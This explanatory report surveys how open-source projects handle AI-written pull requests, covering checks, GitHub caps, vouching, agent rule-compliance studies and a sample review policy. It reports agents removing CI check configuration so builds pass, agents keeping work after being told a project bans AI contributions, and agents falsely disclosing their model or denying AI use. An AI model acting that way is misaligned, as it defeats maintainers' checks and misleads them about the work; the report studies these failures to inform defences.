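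A project can ask more of contributors by requiring **evidence of testing**. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) studied nf-core, a community that builds scientific data pipelines. It found that the odds of a request being closed unmerged were 45% lower if the request mentioned tests and 36% lower if it linked to an issue (a public report of a problem or wish). Careful contributors probably do both anyway, so requiring both from everyone may not improve the work. Two-thirds of the slop requests already linked to an issue. Evidence can also be fake. Afroz and colleagues quote a message to a mentors' mailing list about AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist.

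**Automatic re-runs** remove the need to trust such evidence. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spend no time on a pull request until it has passed all 200 automatic jobs. Chiang reports that pull requests have caused curl no trouble, although a flood of bad security reports led the project to end its bug bounty. A project has to run its own version of the checks, because some contributors' agents change them. Raskin and colleagues found a pull request that removed the configuration of the automatic checks so that the build would pass. The checks also need to run in a sandbox without credentials, since the attack on TanStack began with a proposed change.

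Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects limit how many pull requests a user without write access can have open at once. According to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), a user who reaches the limit has to close or merge one before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access. According to Chiang, since October 28 projects can also automatically exempt accounts that reach a certain age or number of merged requests.

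A cap works against one person who floods one project, but that is not the typical case. The 1,786 slop requests came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account sent one. A cap of one would still let through each account's first request, or about 60% of the total, unless the account already had a request open. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges that the cap does nothing about people who send requests to hundreds of projects. The post includes praise from maintainers of AutoGPT, Homebrew and OpenClaw, but no measurements of review time.

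**Vouching** checks the person rather than the code. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the Ghostty terminal program, released Vouch, a tool for this, in February 2026. He argues that AI removed the natural barrier that had let projects trust strangers by default. With Vouch, existing contributors approve a newcomer by commenting on an issue or discussion, or by running a command. They can also "denounce" somebody, which blocks that person. Each project chooses which activities require a vouch, according to the tool's description in ecosyste.ms' *Vouch*. Hashimoto also leaves the criteria for vouching to the project.

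A later release lets a project keep a separate list of who may vouch, and lets an organization share one list among its projects. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports that unrelated projects can combine their lists too. Sharing lists saves known contributors from having to earn trust again in each project, but it also means that one careless vouch or unfair denunciation can affect many projects. Newcomers without contacts have the most to lose. In Afroz and colleagues' survey, only 39% of practitioners were likely to base trust on verified identity or endorsement.

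In February 2026, GitHub introduced two settings that let a project restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off. With the first, everyone can still read and comment on pull requests, but only people with write access can open them. A project that wants to accept pull requests from one promising newcomer therefore has to grant write access, which allows much more than proposing a change. With the second, the pull request page disappears, including the existing requests. GitHub recommends this mainly for copies of projects hosted elsewhere and for code that people only need to read.

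Some active projects now refuse outside code. Treude and Baltes (2026) report in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that the Ladybird browser accepts changes only from its maintainers. OpenAI's Codex repository takes no outside code because writing it "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) describes similar decisions at tldraw and Flue, whose maintainers prefer to use their own agents. Outsiders can still contribute ideas and bug reports, unless the project also restricts issues to collaborators, which GitHub has allowed since June.

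### Whether agents follow a project's rules

Many projects write rules for AI-generated work instead of limiting who may send it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents follow such rules. They identified four types among 455 rules from 102 communities. These rules ban AI-generated contributions, require disclosure of AI use, require certain checks to be run, or reserve a certain step for a human. They then chose 106 real issues from 49 projects and gave agents each project's files as they stood before the fix, with the later history removed.

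Each agent had to fix the issue and prepare a pull request. In the basic condition, it received no help with the rules. In others, the researchers added either a one-sentence reminder or the exact rule to AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the agents load at the start. If an agent broke a rule in the basic condition, it received one message naming the rule and asking it to correct its submission.

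| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (in OpenCode) | GPT-5.3-Codex (in Codex) | GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | Sonnet 4.6 (in Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | 23% → 81% | 17% → 55% | 40% → 96% | 37% → 97% |
| Run the required checks | 54% → 97% | 4% → 100% | 92% → 100% | 42% → 90% |
| Do not contribute AI work | 0% → 13% | 0% → 7% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

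Each cell shows the share of runs that followed the rule without help, then the share after the message. Without help, the agents opened the file with the rules in only 12 of 347 cases. One message led most of them to add a disclosure or run a check. But when the message told them that the project banned AI contributions and asked them to withdraw, they usually kept the work, and GPT-5.5 did so in all 30 runs.

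Yang, He and Zhou conclude that agents accept instructions that extend their work and resist those that undo it. They suggest that training may never have rewarded agents for stopping, but they did not test this. They slightly overstate their results when they say that agents never refuse. Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 runs after the message, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 when the ban was in AGENTS.md. The results on leaving a step to a human are rough because each agent had only nine or ten runs. The four models tested predate the Claude Fable and GPT-6 models, which may behave differently.

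Disclosures about AI use can be false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI was involved. The harness has access to the name of the model it is running, so it could fill in that name automatically.

Yang, He and Zhou recommend enforcing bans and human-approval rules with controls outside the agent, because clearer wording won't stop an agent that has read the exact rule and still breaks it. They list automatic checks that block a merge, required human review, and bots that close AI-written pull requests. The first two work whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The bots must first detect which requests are AI-written, and if they rely on disclosure, they will mostly penalize honest contributors. The study left out the person running the agent, who can read the rules and decide not to submit.

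### A manifest that states the risk of each change

Rules can also help reviewers decide where to look. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 repositories and found that 58% had instruction files for agents, but only 10% classified contributions by risk and 4% specified what evidence AI-written or risky changes need. It proposes a manifest, a file in the repository that assigns each part of the project a risk level and lists the evidence and human approvals required to change it. The contributor's agent prepares the evidence, the contributor confirms it, and a maintainer decides whether to accept the change.

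Fifteen people, each working with an AI agent, reviewed five invented changes, some with ordinary materials and some with materials based on the manifest. They gave the correct risk level in 37 of 38 reviews with the manifest materials and in 15 of 37 with the ordinary ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the manifest materials at 6.14 and the ordinary ones at 3.27. Another 15 people used agents to prepare evidence for three changes each. All 45 evidence packages had the right risk level and approval status, and 41 also met the strict format.

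The difference in risk levels is less impressive than it looks, because the manifest materials included a summary of the risk and the ordinary ones did not. The experiment shows that reviewers and their agents can find and use a risk level that the project has defined, and that willing contributors can supply the paperwork. It can't show whether a manifest saves maintainers time, helps them find more faults or discourages newcomers, because the researchers used controlled tasks and measured none of these. The paperwork could also become a burden. In the LoopSkill experiment, strict evidence rules stopped seven runs whose code was correct.

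### Review costs and future maintainers

Robles and German studied the policies of 209 projects and found that 42 ban AI-generated contributions. Thirty-four of these projects cited the burden on maintainers, 33 cited the quality of the code and 24 cited copyright. The maintainer of XScreenSaver wrote of the burden, "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it."

Reviewing a first patch often takes the maintainers of the Zig programming language longer than writing the change themselves. They accept this because the patch's author may become a trusted colleague. Review doesn't lead to that if the author merely passes comments to an agent, so Zig bans AI-generated work. Maintainers who have their own agents can also argue that they need a clear bug report more than a stranger's patch.

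Afroz and colleagues fear that restricting who may contribute will leave projects without future maintainers. They call this a rigidity trap. Contributors take years to become maintainers, so a project can seem healthy long after it has stopped attracting new ones. GitHub also concedes that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. AI may have only just encouraged these people to take part. In a survey in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), 80% of respondents agreed that AI support made them more comfortable making a first contribution.

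Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) did not favor automatically closing newcomers' AI-written requests, but only 16.7% would treat them like any others. The most popular condition, which 55.6% chose, was that newcomers show they understand the change before anyone reviews it. This condition answers Zig's objection better than disclosure does, because a contributor who can explain the code may be worth teaching even if an agent wrote it. But a maintainer still has to spend time checking the explanation, and an agent can write that too.

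No published study compares outside contributions before and after projects restricted them, though such a comparison would help to settle the disagreement. Treude and Baltes, who reviewed 50 documents on alternatives to pull requests, plan to make one. Yang, He and Zhou also leave for later work the question of how AI rules affect contributions.

The closest evidence on restricting contributors comes from the period when AI use spread. Across 294 popular projects, Afroz and colleagues found that one-time contributors sent 5.84% more pull requests in 2025 than earlier trends predicted, while the share merged was 18.18% lower than predicted. These figures don't show the effect of restrictions, and other changes in 2025 could have contributed to them. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) found that the supply of beginner tasks and newcomers'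 merge rates had both been falling in popular projects, so a fall in either after a restriction might have happened anyway.

A useful study would compare restricted projects with similar open ones. It would also need to count how many newcomers return, because restrictions are meant to reduce requests. Finding out when a project's restrictions began is difficult because GitHub's interface for researchers gives the project's current settings but not when they changed.

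### A policy for four hours of review a week

Suppose the maintainers of the parsing library have four hours a week for outside contributions and receive more requests than they can read. They could adopt these rules:

1. Open an issue before writing code. Start when a maintainer has accepted the issue and assigned it to you.
2. Keep only one pull request open at a time.
3. For a bug fix, add a test that fails on the current version and passes with your change. The project will run all the tests before anyone reads your code.
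4. Explain in your own words what the change does and what you have not checked. Name any AI tools you used, which will not count against you.
5. Be ready to answer a question about any line.
6. Only a maintainer may merge a change.

The first rule matters most, because it settles whether a change is wanted before anyone spends time on it. Requiring a link to an issue would achieve much less, since most slop pull requests already have one. The cap on open pull requests per user is a GitHub setting. Karlovská (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, suggested a cap of two or three for GRASS, a mapping program, but one is more realistic with so little review time. The maintainers can leave the list of exemptions empty at first, as Choinière did in the same discussion, so that the cap still applies if somebody takes over a trusted contributor's account.

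The third and fourth rules should also appear in AGENTS.md, and a bot can post one reminder of what is missing. Maintainers should not rely on agents to obey the first and last rules. An automatic check can reject requests without an assigned issue, and repository permissions can prevent outsiders from merging. The tests run in a sandbox with the project's own settings, and a maintainer separately reviews any change to existing tests, dependencies or the build.

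With invented but plausible numbers, the week might look like this:

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new issues and accept some | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Take a first look at requests that passed the checks | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Review known contributors' work in full | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Review first-time contributors' work in full | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Answer objections to closed requests | 2 | 5 | 10 |
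| Total | | | 240 |

The maintainers can complete five full reviews a week, so they should accept only about five issues a week for outsiders to work on. If they accepted seven and received a good submission for each, the backlog would grow by two a week and reach 52 submissions after six months. Telling people at the start that the project has no room for a change is kinder than letting their finished work wait in the backlog.

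First-time contributors get an hour of their own because they would otherwise lose out to people whose work is quicker to review. Maintainers can also set aside a few small issues for them. LLVM, a large compiler project, bans AI tools on such issues so that newcomers learn by working on the issues themselves. A small project can't enforce such a ban, but it can assign each issue to one person and ask them about their solution.

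The policy doesn't include vouching, because a maintainer already decides whether to assign each issue. It doesn't include the threat of a ban either, because bans deter little when a new account is free, as the spot-check calculation for contests showed. If too many pull requests still pass the checks, the maintainers should first accept fewer issues. If that fails, they can restrict pull requests to collaborators for a month, announce the end date, and continue to let others open issues.

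Before starting, the maintainers should record how many first-time contributors had a change merged in the past six months, how many of them came back, and roughly how long review took. They should record the same figures six months later. If fewer newcomers are returning and the maintainers have review time to spare, they should accept more issues or raise the cap.
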